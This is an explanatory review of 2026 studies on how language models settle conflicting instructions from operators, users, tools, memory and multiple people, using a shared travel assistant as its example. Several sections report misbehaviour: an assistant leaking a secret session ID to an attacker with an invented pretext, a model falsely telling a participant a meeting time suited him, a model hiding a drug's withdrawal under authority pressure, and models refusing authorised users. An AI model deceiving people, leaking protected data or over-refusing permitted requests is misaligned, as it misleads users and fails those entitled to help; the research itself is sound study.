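Asking often enough won't necessarily let Ben overcome a model's resistance, because the model may not treat every repetition as new evidence. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) study a prompt that contains a question, the same assertion repeated *N* times and a fixed ending, such as a cue for the answer. They prove that as *N* grows, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt approaches a fixed limit, and so do the probabilities of the possible next words.

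This happens because attention takes a weighted average. In a simplified one-layer model, suppose the original question has a weight of 9 and each copy of the assertion has a weight of 1, before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. *N* copies then have a combined share of *N*/(*N* + 9), which is 10% for one copy, 25% for three and 99% for a thousand. The share can't exceed 100%, so further copies eventually make almost no difference.

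Whether the model changes its answer depends on the assertion's strength, which is how far the assertion would move the model if it had a full share. Suppose the model's preference for the asserted answer over its original one starts at −3, and the assertion adds its strength multiplied by its share.

| Strength of the assertion | Preference after unlimited repetition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
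| +2 | −1 | The answer never changes |
| +5 | +2 | The answer changes at the 14th copy |
| +40 | +37 | The answer changes at the first copy |

Hu and colleagues measure this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If this difference approaches a positive limit as the assertion is repeated, enough repetition makes the model prefer the asserted answer. If the limit is negative, even unlimited repetition leaves the original answer ahead. The limit depends on both the question and the model. The theorem doesn't require the difference to move steadily toward its limit, so the model's answer could change after a few copies and change back later.

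The proof assumes that RoPE is the model's only form of position encoding, that its internal numbers stay bounded, that it runs without randomness and that the context can be infinitely long. The researchers checked the theory on six models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 repetitions. On average, their estimate of the limit correctly predicted whether the answer would change about 80–86% of the time, depending on the type of change and the number of repetitions. The estimate uses the model's internal state after those same hundreds of repetitions, so this is less impressive than a forecast from a short prompt would be. The experiments varied repetition directly, so they test its causal effect, but only in small models answering factual questions.

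Ben's three requests are far from the limit. Under the theory, they could change the booking or have no effect, and finding out which requires an experiment. Each repetition also pushes Ana's request further from the end of the context, so a test should compare Ben's repetitions with neutral text of the same length. If the assistant replies between his requests, the theorem no longer applies directly, because the replies interrupt the run of identical text. The model's earlier answers may also make it more or less likely to change the booking.

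## Experiments that change only the order or placement of instructions

In theory, either Ana or Ben could gain from the order of their messages. To find out who does, an experiment must keep the wording of the instructions fixed and change only how they reach the model. Laddha and colleagues ran many such experiments in 2026 with their WhoWins benchmark.

### How WhoWins works

WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios. Each contains a small task and several instructions that can't all be followed in one reply. In one, the model has to write data for a web service, and the instructions conflict over whether to write field names as "account_id", "accountId" or something else. In others, they conflict over which tool to call first, where to save a file, the order of three steps, or whether to carry out an action or decline it. The researchers tried to make every option equally reasonable. For example, the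 model has little reason to choose a folder named "/scratch/a" over one named "/scratch/b", or the reverse, except who asked for it and how the request arrived.

The instructions come from up to five sources.

| Source | Where its instruction appears | Label above the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | System message (developer message on gpt-oss) | "Operator policy for this deployment." |
| Repository configuration | The same message as the operator's | "Repository configuration for this workspace." |
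| User | User message | None |
| Tool result | Tool message | "Returned by the config_read tool." |
| Saved memory note | User message | "Your saved note from an earlier session." |

None of these sources is a second person. The user and the memory note are the closest match to Ana and Ben because both appear in the user role, but the note is supposed to be the user's own.

Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: five from the Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5 and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss. They ran the Qwen models with and without a reasoning step before the answer, while gpt-oss always reasons, which makes 26 configurations. Programs, rather than a second language model, scored all 1,887,356 replies by checking, for instance, which tool the model called first. They wrote down their findings from Qwen 3 before computing any results for the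 other two families, which makes it less likely that they picked out patterns that arose by chance.

Most of the rates in these experiments count only decided replies. A reply is usable if the length limit didn't cut it off and the programs could read it. A usable reply is decided if it follows an option that exactly one of the competing sources asked for. Suppose that 48 of 100 usable replies follow the user, 32 follow the saved note and 20 follow neither. The user's rate is then 60%, because 48 of the 80 decided replies follow the user. This rate doesn't show how often the model picks a side, and the 20 excluded replies may include some that ask a question before acting, which could be the best response to Ana and Ben.

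### One message or two

In one experiment, the user's instruction conflicted with the saved note, and the task came after both. The researchers sent all three as one message or as three separate messages, and tested both orders of the two instructions. For each order, the text was the same except for the markers between messages.

Across 26 configurations, the first instruction won 72% to 95% of decided replies when the instructions were in one message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. Its share fell in every configuration, by 20 to 61 percentage points. The table shows this result by family, along with two others from the same study.

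| Share of decided replies | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two instructions wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later instruction wins, among user, tool and memory messages | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator or repository instruction wins when it comes before the other | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

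Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the first instruction 85% of the time when both instructions were in one message and 26% of the time when they were in separate messages. If the travel assistant behaved the same way, Ana would usually get her morning train when the application combined the two requests, and Ben would usually get his evening train when it sent them separately.

The advantage of coming first within a message also appeared in the system message, where the second of two conflicting instructions was followed only 11% to 36% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an engineering case consistent with this. An agent kept timing out because its instructions required it to read a file when it had no tools. Adding a correction below that requirement fixed two of four failing examples. Placing a new version above it, and stating that this version took precedence,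 fixed all four. Since the position and the wording changed together, the case can't show which of them mattered, and it involves only four examples. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found only small order effects between opposing personas in one system prompt.

When the instructions came in separate messages, the Qwen 3 models somewhat favoured the later one, in line with OpenAI's published rule that the later message wins. OpenAI's own gpt-oss models followed the first message 53% of the time, whereas a model that always applied the rule would never follow it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the note is labelled as coming from an earlier session, which is a reason to prefer the user's instruction even when it comes first. A share near 50% can also result from a fixed preference instead of random choice. A model that always picked "/scratch/a" regardless of order would follow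 the first instruction exactly half the time.

### The operator's instruction

Under an instruction hierarchy, the operator's instruction should override later ones from lower-ranked sources. In the main WhoWins experiment, the operator's instruction was in the system message, which always came first. On the Qwen 3 models, it won only 6% to 17% of conflicts with later instructions. Early instructions from the user, a tool or the saved note won 11% to 31% of their conflicts with later ones, so the operator's higher rank gave it no visible protection on these models.

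The operator won 63% of decided replies from the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model and 76% from the 120-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with how OpenAI trained these models, which was to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. But gpt-oss also differs from Qwen in its chat format and other respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

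These two figures also exclude many replies. About 51% of gpt-oss-120b's usable replies followed the operator, 16% followed the later instruction and 33% followed neither. For gpt-oss-20b, the shares were about 35%, 20% and 45%. Many of the replies in the last group took no action and asked for missing material. In one example, gpt-oss-120b asked for the records it was supposed to clean up, which is reasonable but isn't the same as noticing a conflict and asking who should decide.

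The researchers also moved the operator's instruction after its rival, which raised its share by 20 to 48 percentage points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. Qwen 3.5 doesn't accept a system message in that position. Since neither the wording nor the role changed, this is good evidence that position itself matters, even when a source has a higher rank.

The system role could be a disadvantage. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator instruction that came first won less often in the system role than when the researchers moved it and its label into the user role. The system role did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. This may be partly because the software puts the list of available tools next to the system message, so changing the role also changes what surrounds the instruction. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no configuration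 showed a clear loss. On gpt-oss, the developer role helped by 11 to 26 points in the other types of task.

### Longer text and reasoning

Real system prompts are much longer than one line. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues placed each instruction as a sentence somewhere in the middle of realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words with house rules, or a page of dated notes.

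With realistic text, the share of conflicts the operator won on gpt-oss fell from 85% to 70% on the larger model and from 76% to 46% on the smaller one. In conflicts between the other sources, the later instruction won more often than before, 61% to 67% of the time. The operator's share fell even more on the largest Qwen 3.5 model without reasoning, from 47% to 15%. On Qwen 3, where the operator had been winning no more than about 20% of these conflicts, realistic text helped it in half of the configurations.

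The longer texts differ from the short ones in many ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It does suggest that the one-line tests overstate how well gpt-oss protects the operator. The recency effect between messages also appeared in realistic text, where the later instruction won more than half the time in 25 of 26 configurations.

Reasoning before answering reduced some order effects but did not remove them. When conflicting instructions were in the same message, reasoning made Qwen 3 models follow the first one less often, by 4 to 13 percentage points, but they still followed it at least 72% of the time. Reasoning weakened the recency effect between messages in 4 of the 12 Qwen models and strengthened it in none. With reasoning, most Qwen 3 models followed the operator more often, while most Qwen 3.5 models did so less often. The researchers used different sampling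 settings with and without reasoning, so these comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Telling the model which instruction has priority

The travel company's line that the account holder decides would tell the assistant how to choose between Ana's and Ben's instructions about trains, without adding a competing one. WhoWins includes a similar test. The system message contained the rule that lower priority numbers win, and two conflicting instructions were then sent as user messages with the same label and different numbers from 1 to 6. The higher-priority instruction came first in half the trials, so a model that relied only on order would follow the rule 50% of the time.

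The smallest Qwen models did little better than that, but many others followed the rule most of the time. Reasoning helped more consistently here than elsewhere. It raised the largest Qwen 3.5 model's share from 76% to 95%, and the 27-billion-parameter version with reasoning reached 99%. The gpt-oss models followed the rule in 92% and 94% of decided replies.

Counting every usable reply lowers the 99% to 87%, because some replies followed neither instruction, and lowers the 92% for gpt-oss-20b to 48%. Laddha and colleagues conclude that no configuration kept even two priority levels in order in 95% of usable replies. That standard is demanding, and a reply that asks a sensible question counts as a failure. The results still show that a written rule can greatly reduce the influence of order.

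*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar limits when a user's saved memory conflicted with a "skill", a written procedure for an AI agent. Adding a line that gave the skill absolute precedence led gpt-oss to follow the skill in 97% to 100% of conflicts over facts, formats and procedures. On the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the same line raised compliance with the skill from 39% to 65% in conflicts over formats but lowered it from 52% to 41% in conflicts over facts. Tests on ManyIH, a benchmark with up to twelve priority levels, also showed that models do not always follow a declared hierarchy.

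The rule can also have effects its writer didn't intend. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* describes a model that had usually refused irreversible actions, such as deleting accounts, when the user's memory forbade them. The precedence line, meant for mundane configuration conflicts, removed this protection. A line giving the account holder the final decision might similarly lead an assistant to ignore Ben's statement that he can't travel in the morning, although the company meant it only to settle disagreements about preferences.

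### Predicting conflicts between three or more sources

Suppose Cara joins the trip and wants the noon train. Even if researchers had tested every pair of travellers thousands of times, they couldn't be sure whose request the assistant would follow when all three asked. Laddha and colleagues show why with an example that also applies to the travellers. Suppose that each time the assistant runs, it has a ranking of the three and follows whoever ranks highest among those who asked.

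| Ranking, highest to lowest | Share of runs in case 1 | Share of runs in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara | 50% | 20% |
| Ben, Ana, Cara | 20% | 50% |
| Cara, Ben, Ana | 30% | 0% |
| Cara, Ana, Ben | 0% | 30% |

In both cases, Ana and Ben each win half of the conflicts between them, and each beats Cara 70% of the time. But when all three make requests, Ana wins 50% of the time in case 1 and 20% in case 2, so testing more conflicts between two people could not show which case is true.

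Forecasting the larger conflict requires another assumption. Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Each option then has a fixed weight, and its chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the chances are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

The researchers' simplest forecast uses only position. It scores the first instruction 0, the last 1, and any others at even intervals between them. If the later of two instructions wins 80% of the time, the first has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 4. An instruction halfway between them would have a weight of 2, the square root of 4. A second forecast also multiplies each instruction's weight by the strength of its source, which might be 6 for the operator and 1 for every other source.

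| Conflict | Weights, in order | Chances of winning, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, position only | 1, 4 | 20%, 80% |
| Three instructions, position only | 1, 2, 4 | 14%, 29%, 57% |
| Two instructions, operator first | 6, 4 | 60%, 40% |
| Three instructions, operator first | 6, 2, 4 | 50%, 17%, 33% |

Laddha and colleagues fitted forecasts like these to conflicts between two sources, then tested them on conflicts between three or five. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0% is as good as a uniform guess and 100% matches a reference based on how often each source won for that set of sources in that order.

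Forecasts based on position alone recovered 50% to 62% of this gap on Qwen 3, 5% to 50% on Qwen 3.5, 27% on gpt-oss-120b and only 1% on gpt-oss-20b. This is probably because Qwen 3 tended to follow later messages whoever sent the earlier one, so one rule about position worked for most conflicts. On gpt-oss, an early instruction did well if it came from the operator but had little or no advantage otherwise, and position alone can't distinguish these cases.

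Adding a strength for each source improved the forecast for both gpt-oss models but for only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. It recovered only about 12% of the gap on gpt-oss-20b and 43% on gpt-oss-120b, so a fixed strength per source doesn't fully describe what these models do.

Knowing whether each instruction came before or after the task helped more consistently, improving the forecast in every configuration. On Qwen 3, the later instruction's share was 17 to 29 points lower when both instructions came before the task than when the later one followed it. The researchers suggest that a model may treat an instruction that follows the task as a correction. In a group chat, it might therefore matter whether Ben writes before or after someone says "please book the train", as well as whether he writes after Ana.

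None of these forecasts can reliably predict individual replies. Even the reference was right about the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies, because the outcome also depended on the scenario, the position of the task and chance. De facto priority based on position is therefore a tendency, and Ana couldn't count on it even if she knew about it.

### When several sources agree

If Ana and Cara want the morning train and Ben wants the evening one, a majority rule would always choose the morning. WhoWins has several sources ask for the same option and measures how often the larger group wins. The sources split two against one, three against one, three against two or four against one.

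The larger group won between 66% and 75% of decided replies. Luce's axiom suggests adding up the chances of each source in the group, which gave a forecast of 68% or 69% for every configuration. The results were close to the forecast, ranging from 3 points below it to 7 points above.

Having more supporters therefore helped an option mainly by giving it more chances to be picked. Agreement itself added little, and a single source could still win fairly often against a larger group. If a model followed one source at random, the larger group would win about 69% of the time, with every possible grouping counted equally.

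Each supporter gave the instruction in the same words, so the model may have responded to the number of supporters or just to the number of times the text appeared. Two people who reach the same view for different reasons would provide stronger support, but these short instructions contained no reasons.

### Conflicts over several turns

WhoWins includes no closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an older comparison that includes GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Across its 3,538 examples, system messages have the highest priority, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool output.

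In one part, the system message set formatting rules for a conversation with two user turns, and the researchers added conflicts at successive points. The scores measure how well the final reply followed the rules.

| Situation | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system message, no conflict | 86.8 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| The model's earlier reply broke the rules | 78.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
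| The earlier user message conflicted with the rules | 73.2 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
| The current user message conflicted with the rules | 28.6 | 6.3 | 17.7 |
| Rules in the current user message, earlier turn conflicted | 86.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

The last two rows show how strongly these models favoured the current message. Earlier conflicts had almost no effect when the current message contained the rules, but even GPT-4o usually broke the rules when the current message contradicted them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this rule-breaking to training on conversations in which users change their requests.

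The experiment added conflicting material from row to row instead of moving a fixed pair of instructions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. The conflicting instructions also differ in rank, so the system message should have won. The researchers found that stricter wording helped whichever instruction used it. WhoWins avoids this effect by keeping the text fixed.

They also tried stating the full hierarchy at the top of the system message. This didn't noticeably improve results, whereas the numbered priorities in WhoWins did. Newer models may be better at applying such a rule, or comparing two numbers may be easier than working out which source each instruction came from.

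Models don't always follow the newest message in a longer conversation. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes conversations in which the model had helped the user build a case against bringing back an employee, and the user then asked for an email rehiring him. Some models nearly always withheld the email, while others always wrote it. All five models tested without the earlier conversation wrote it every time. Some models were also more likely to resist the request if the user had seemed unsure earlier.

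For a shared assistant, this could favour whoever speaks first and gets the assistant to agree. If the assistant has already spent several turns helping Ana plan a morning journey, Ben's later message may influence it less than if he had sent it straight after her first request. But the experiment involved only one user, who changed course, and a model may have more reason to hesitate over a personnel decision than over a train time.

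### Dates, documents and compatible requests

A message can come later in the text without being newer. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues separate position from date in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026). They gave seven small open-weight models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite predictions, and asked them whether a risk would be high or low. In one experiment, both sources had dates, and the newer one was always right. The researchers placed the newer source either first or last in the prompt.

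The models generally followed the newer evidence whether it came first or last, and more consistently than they followed warnings that a source was unreliable. But they were usually more accurate when the newer evidence came last. When both sources covered the same period, later placement still helped, so the stated date and the position in the text had separate effects.

Most order-swap tests of chat messages can't separate the effect of a message's position from the effect of when it was sent, because the later message in the text is also the one sent later. An application could show the time of each message, but if Ben wrote after Ana, this might only make the assistant favour him more consistently. Newer measurements are better evidence of a current risk, but Ben's message isn't better evidence of what Ana wants just because he sent it later.

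Later evidence doesn't always have more influence, either. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested models on questions with conflicting documents and found that the models were less likely to abandon their original answer when the documents supporting it came first. This primacy effect contrasts with the recency effect that Carletti and colleagues found, so a result about the order of evidence in one task may not carry over to another, let alone to instructions.

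Order can also affect instructions that don't conflict. In *Order Matters* (2025), Zeng, He and colleagues gave models tasks with seven or nine compatible requirements, such as a language, a length and certain keywords. They measured each requirement's difficulty by how often models failed it, then arranged the same requirements in different orders. Their main test used 200 tasks, each with ten combinations of requirements in twelve orders, for a total of 24,000 prompts.

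Most models did better with the hardest requirements first. Switching from easiest-first to hardest-first order raised the share of requirements that Llama-3-8B met from 53% to 61%. Its share rose much more for the language requirement, from 28% to 67%, but fell slightly for requirements about how the reply should start or end. When the user introduced the requirements one at a time over several turns, the difference in the overall share grew to about 25 points for both Llama 3 models.

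The models included GPT-4o-mini, but it dates from 2024, as do the closed models in IHEval. Neither study swaps the order of two conflicting instructions of equal rank, so they don't show what a current closed model would do with Ana's and Ben's instructions.

Zeng and colleagues show that a request can fail even when it doesn't conflict with any other. If Ana asks for a seat near the door and Ben asks for a table, the assistant could satisfy both, but it might still miss Ana's request because of its position in the list. Ana would see only that her request had failed and might wrongly conclude that the assistant had put Ben first.

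## Experiments with named users and declared ranks

WhoWins never tested one user's instruction against another person's. When people give conflicting instructions, their job titles and tone could also affect whom the assistant follows. A company can try to prevent this by declaring a rank, as the travel company would if it wrote that the account holder decides.

Yang and colleagues tested declared ranks in Muses-Bench, the benchmark behind their study of 26 models. Its users are simulated employees with names, roles and authority levels from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. The researchers fix the priorities in advance, differently for each of three scenarios, so the model never has to work out the priority weights in their formula.

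| Scenario | The assistant's task | Whose wishes have priority |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Handle requests from 2 to 10 users, some of which conflict | The user with the higher authority level |
| Controlling access | Share a restricted resource, such as a salary database, only with the right people | Users on a list of authorised names, whatever their rank |
| Scheduling a meeting | Find a time by talking to the participants | Everyone equally, but the time must suit all who have to attend |

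In the first scenario, the model receives all the requests in one user message, with a label on each. For example, a chief executive wants to halt development of a new model and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Under the prompt's instructions, the model must follow the higher authority when requests conflict and satisfy all requests that don't.

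The selection score measures whether the model keeps the right requests. It is an F1 score, which is twice the number of correctly kept requests, divided by the number the model kept plus the number it should have kept. If a model should keep four requests but keeps only three of them, plus one it should have refused, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 75%. The execution score is the share of checkable requirements, such as a word limit, that the reply meets.

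Muses-Bench therefore tests obedience to a given hierarchy. A high score doesn't show that the hierarchy is fair, or that the assistant would treat people fairly without one.

### Following the higher rank

The newest models in the study were usually good at picking the right requests, but the other tasks exposed larger differences.

| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Access for authorised users | Successful meetings |
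|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59.1 | 54.6 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 58.9 |

Newer models weren't always better at selection. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, partly because it kept only 46% of the requests it should have kept. An assistant with this problem might drop Ben's request for a window seat even though it doesn't conflict with anything Ana wants.

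Execution scores were lower when users' requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.86 with compatible requests and 0.62 with conflicting ones, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Scores fell less for the newest models, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3.

Disagreement may not explain all of this gap, because the two sets contain different requests. Yang and colleagues checked this on four models by giving each model one person's request and removing everyone else's. For the conflict set, they used the requests of the highest-ranked users.

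| Model | Compatible set, one person alone | Conflict set, with rivals | Conflict set, one person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

Removing the rivals raised the scores of GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B, so disagreement probably did hurt them. It made no real difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. Even without rivals, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9 and 21 points lower on the conflict set than on the compatible one, which suggests that the conflict set's requests are harder for them. The check didn't include Claude Haiku 4.5 or the newest models, so it's unclear how much of their drop comes from conflict.

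Stating the hierarchy more formally didn't reliably help. The researchers added a verified register of each user's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and the changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

### Job titles and speaking order

A job title can mislead a model about who should make a decision. Suppose Ana is an intern who organises the team's trip and Ben is her manager. The company may want Ana to decide about trains, but a model might defer to Ben because managers usually outrank interns.

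Yang and colleagues tested whether a declared rank overrides a misleading job title by giving the highest authority level to the person with the most junior title. The prompt explained that authority came from owning the task, not from the title. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B followed the stated levels about as well as before, with changes of less than one point, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's execution score fell from 70.3% to 63.6%.

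No Muses-Bench experiment, including those in the appendices, swaps the order in which people speak or compares someone who asks once with someone who repeats the request. Yang and colleagues' suggestion that models without an explicit rule may favour assertive wording or frequent speakers is therefore a conjecture. They did vary how they wrote names into the text, but this made little difference in the access-control scenario.

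Order could still have affected the instruction-following scores without anyone noticing. All the requests appear in one message, and the models in WhoWins strongly favoured the first of two instructions in that format. If the Muses-Bench models do the same, they might make more mistakes when the highest-ranked person's request comes last. Researchers could check this by shuffling the requests within the existing scenarios.

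### A rule under pressure for ten rounds

The access-control scenario also has a declared rule, the list of authorised names, but the conversation can last ten rounds. Simulated users without permission try to get the information, sometimes by falsely claiming authorisation, creating urgency or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users to whom the model reveals nothing.

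Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97% to 82% by the fifth round, then stayed there. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an attacker's first request. After the attacker invented a pretext, it revealed a secret session ID while still insisting that it couldn't give access. Some models avoided leaks partly by refusing too many requests. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost everything private but gave authorised users their information only 60% of the time.

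Repetition alone may not explain these declines, because the simulated users respond to the assistant and can try new arguments. The presence of other people also affected the results, but differently for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation with several people, but by only 7 when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in the group, but leaked information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the attacker. Yang and colleagues suggest that legitimate users in the group help keep the assistant to the policy, but this wouldn't explain Claude's result.

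### Meetings between equals

The scheduling scenario is most like Ana and Ben's situation because everyone's preferences have equal weight. It was also the hardest for most of the newest models. GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate, at 80% of meetings.

In one failure, Llama-3-70B announced that the group had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30. A participant named Rupert had just said he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of system maintenance. The model told him it had found a time that worked for him as well.

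Much of the difficulty came from having several people speak. When one organiser spoke for everyone, using the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across the four models tested. But an assistant succeeds in this scenario by finding a time that all the required people can accept. The scores therefore don't show whose wishes a model would override when no option suits everyone, as with Ana and Ben, who each want a different train.

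### Status without a declared rank

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how status affects which instruction a model follows when no rule says that it should. It began with chat roles, giving six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conflicting formatting instructions in the system message and the user message, such as one to write at least ten sentences and another to write fewer than five. The models followed the system message in only about 10% to 46% of replies on average, although they met 75% to 91% of the same requirements when there was no conflict.

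For three of the models, the researchers then put both instructions in a single user message and attributed each to a different source. They contrasted a chief executive with an intern, an article in the journal *Nature* with a personal blog, and a large majority of experts with a minority. The table shows how often each model followed the higher-status source, counting only replies that followed exactly one instruction.

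| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every figure for status is higher than the same model's figure for the system role. Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn social hierarchies from ordinary text and that these hierarchies influence them more than chat roles do. But this comparison overstates the effect of status, because each instruction came from the high-status source half the time, so a model that ignored status would score 50%. Qwen-7B scored only slightly above that for the executive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern about twice as often as the executive. Only the appeal to a majority clearly made all three models more likely to follow an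 instruction.

The majority in that experiment existed only in the wording. In a group chat, a model might likewise give Ben's request more weight if he writes that most of the group prefers the evening train, without checking whether they do.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues also tested both orders and found that order had little influence, unlike in WhoWins. The two experiments used different models and instructions. The options in WhoWins were meant to be equally reasonable, whereas all six models in *Control Illusion* preferred lowercase to capitals, for instance. Order may matter most when a model has no other reason to choose.

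Chat roles work better in some newer models. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared how often an instruction in the system message won with how often it would be expected to win if both instructions were in the user message. The system role helped in three of eight models, by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B. It made no clear difference in two models and lowered the win rate by 15 to 29 points in the other three (two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B).

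A model might also favour someone for reasons other than status. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) separates social authority, such as role and credibility, from priority based on the severity of a person's need. If Ben has to reach a hospital by evening, that's a reason to consider his request even if Ana outranks him, but a single authority number can't represent that reason.

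### Up to twelve declared ranks

A large group chat may need more than two ranks, for instance for administrators, moderators and ordinary members. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the IHEval team) tested up to twelve in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, ManyIH, has 853 tasks in which each ranked instruction has a number, and the lowest number takes priority in a conflict. In one coding task, the rank 1 instruction is to include one type of software licence, the rank 2 instruction is to include another, and the rank 10 instruction is to include none. The researchers assigned the ranks at random, so an instruction's position did not indicate its priority.

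The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%. A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction, so these figures understate how often models follow individual instructions. Each coding task has six winning instructions, and the program must also work. GPT-5.4 followed all six in 68% of coding tasks, about the rate expected if it had a 94% chance of following each one independently. Some of the automatic checks are also unreliable. A person reviewed 100 of the checks generated for the other half of the benchmark and judged 81 faithful to the instruction. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a successful model could still pass at least 80% of the tasks.

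To test the effect of more ranks, the researchers kept the number of winning instructions at six and compared versions of the coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 ranks. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points from the easiest version to the hardest, depending on the model. The number of conflicts also rose, from none to almost ten per task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more ranks from that of more conflicts.

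How the ranks were written also mattered. When the researchers switched to a scale on which the highest number wins, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the coding tasks, although the order of priority was the same. Changing each number on this scale by up to three, without changing the order, switched the result between pass and fail in 16% of GPT-5.4's tasks. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, the model has to interpret the numbers as text, so they can accidentally affect its behavior in ways unrelated to the order they declare.

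GPT-5.4 passed 16% of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 61% with high reasoning effort. This suggests the model can apply the ranks but needs to reason through them, which an assistant set up for quick replies may not do.

### Advice and action in law and medicine

*To Whom Do Language Models Align?* examines conflicts that declared rank alone may not resolve correctly. For example, a hospital administrator might tell a medical assistant to cut costs in a way the evidence doesn't support. The study covers ten models and 7,136 legal and medical scenarios in which the demands of users, institutional authorities and professional standards conflict.

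The models didn't rank these parties consistently. They upheld professional standards when asked for advice, but often didn't when asked to carry out a task with the same content, such as drafting a document. Whether users or authorities had more influence differed between medicine and law, and the patterns also varied between model families.

The most common failure was leaving out a relevant fact that the model knew. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning that a drug had been withdrawn from the market. Under pressure from an authority, it recommended the drug anyway and didn't mention the withdrawal in its answer.

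If the same difference between advice and action applies to shared assistants, an assistant might follow one user's preference when Ana and Ben ask "Which train should we take?" and the other's when they say "Book our train." Testing only the question may then poorly predict the booking. The study's scenarios aren't disputes between equal users, so this possibility needs its own test.

### Moving the decision into software

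A developer can also take part of the decision away from the model. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built software that sits around a language model and handles a request in four steps:

1. An ordinary program looks up each person's authority and permissions.
2. A language model plans how to treat each person. It receives the ranks as fixed data and may not change them.
3. A separate model call writes each person's reply, using only that person's history and the relevant part of the plan.
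4. Another program checks the replies. It replaces any that would reveal protected information and sends back those that break a formatting requirement.

Fan and colleagues compared this with the usual Muses-Bench setup, in which one model handles everyone together. They used the same instruction-following and access-control scenarios.

| Model | Accuracy in conflicts, before and after | Access for authorised users, before and after |
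|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% → 97% | 60% → 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85% → 96% | 72% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 92% | 70% → 99% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 31% → 78% | 26% → 59% |

All four models scored 100% on privacy, but the design makes that result almost certain. The final program searches each reply for the same protected strings that the privacy score counts. If a model revealed a secret in different words, both the program and the score could miss it.

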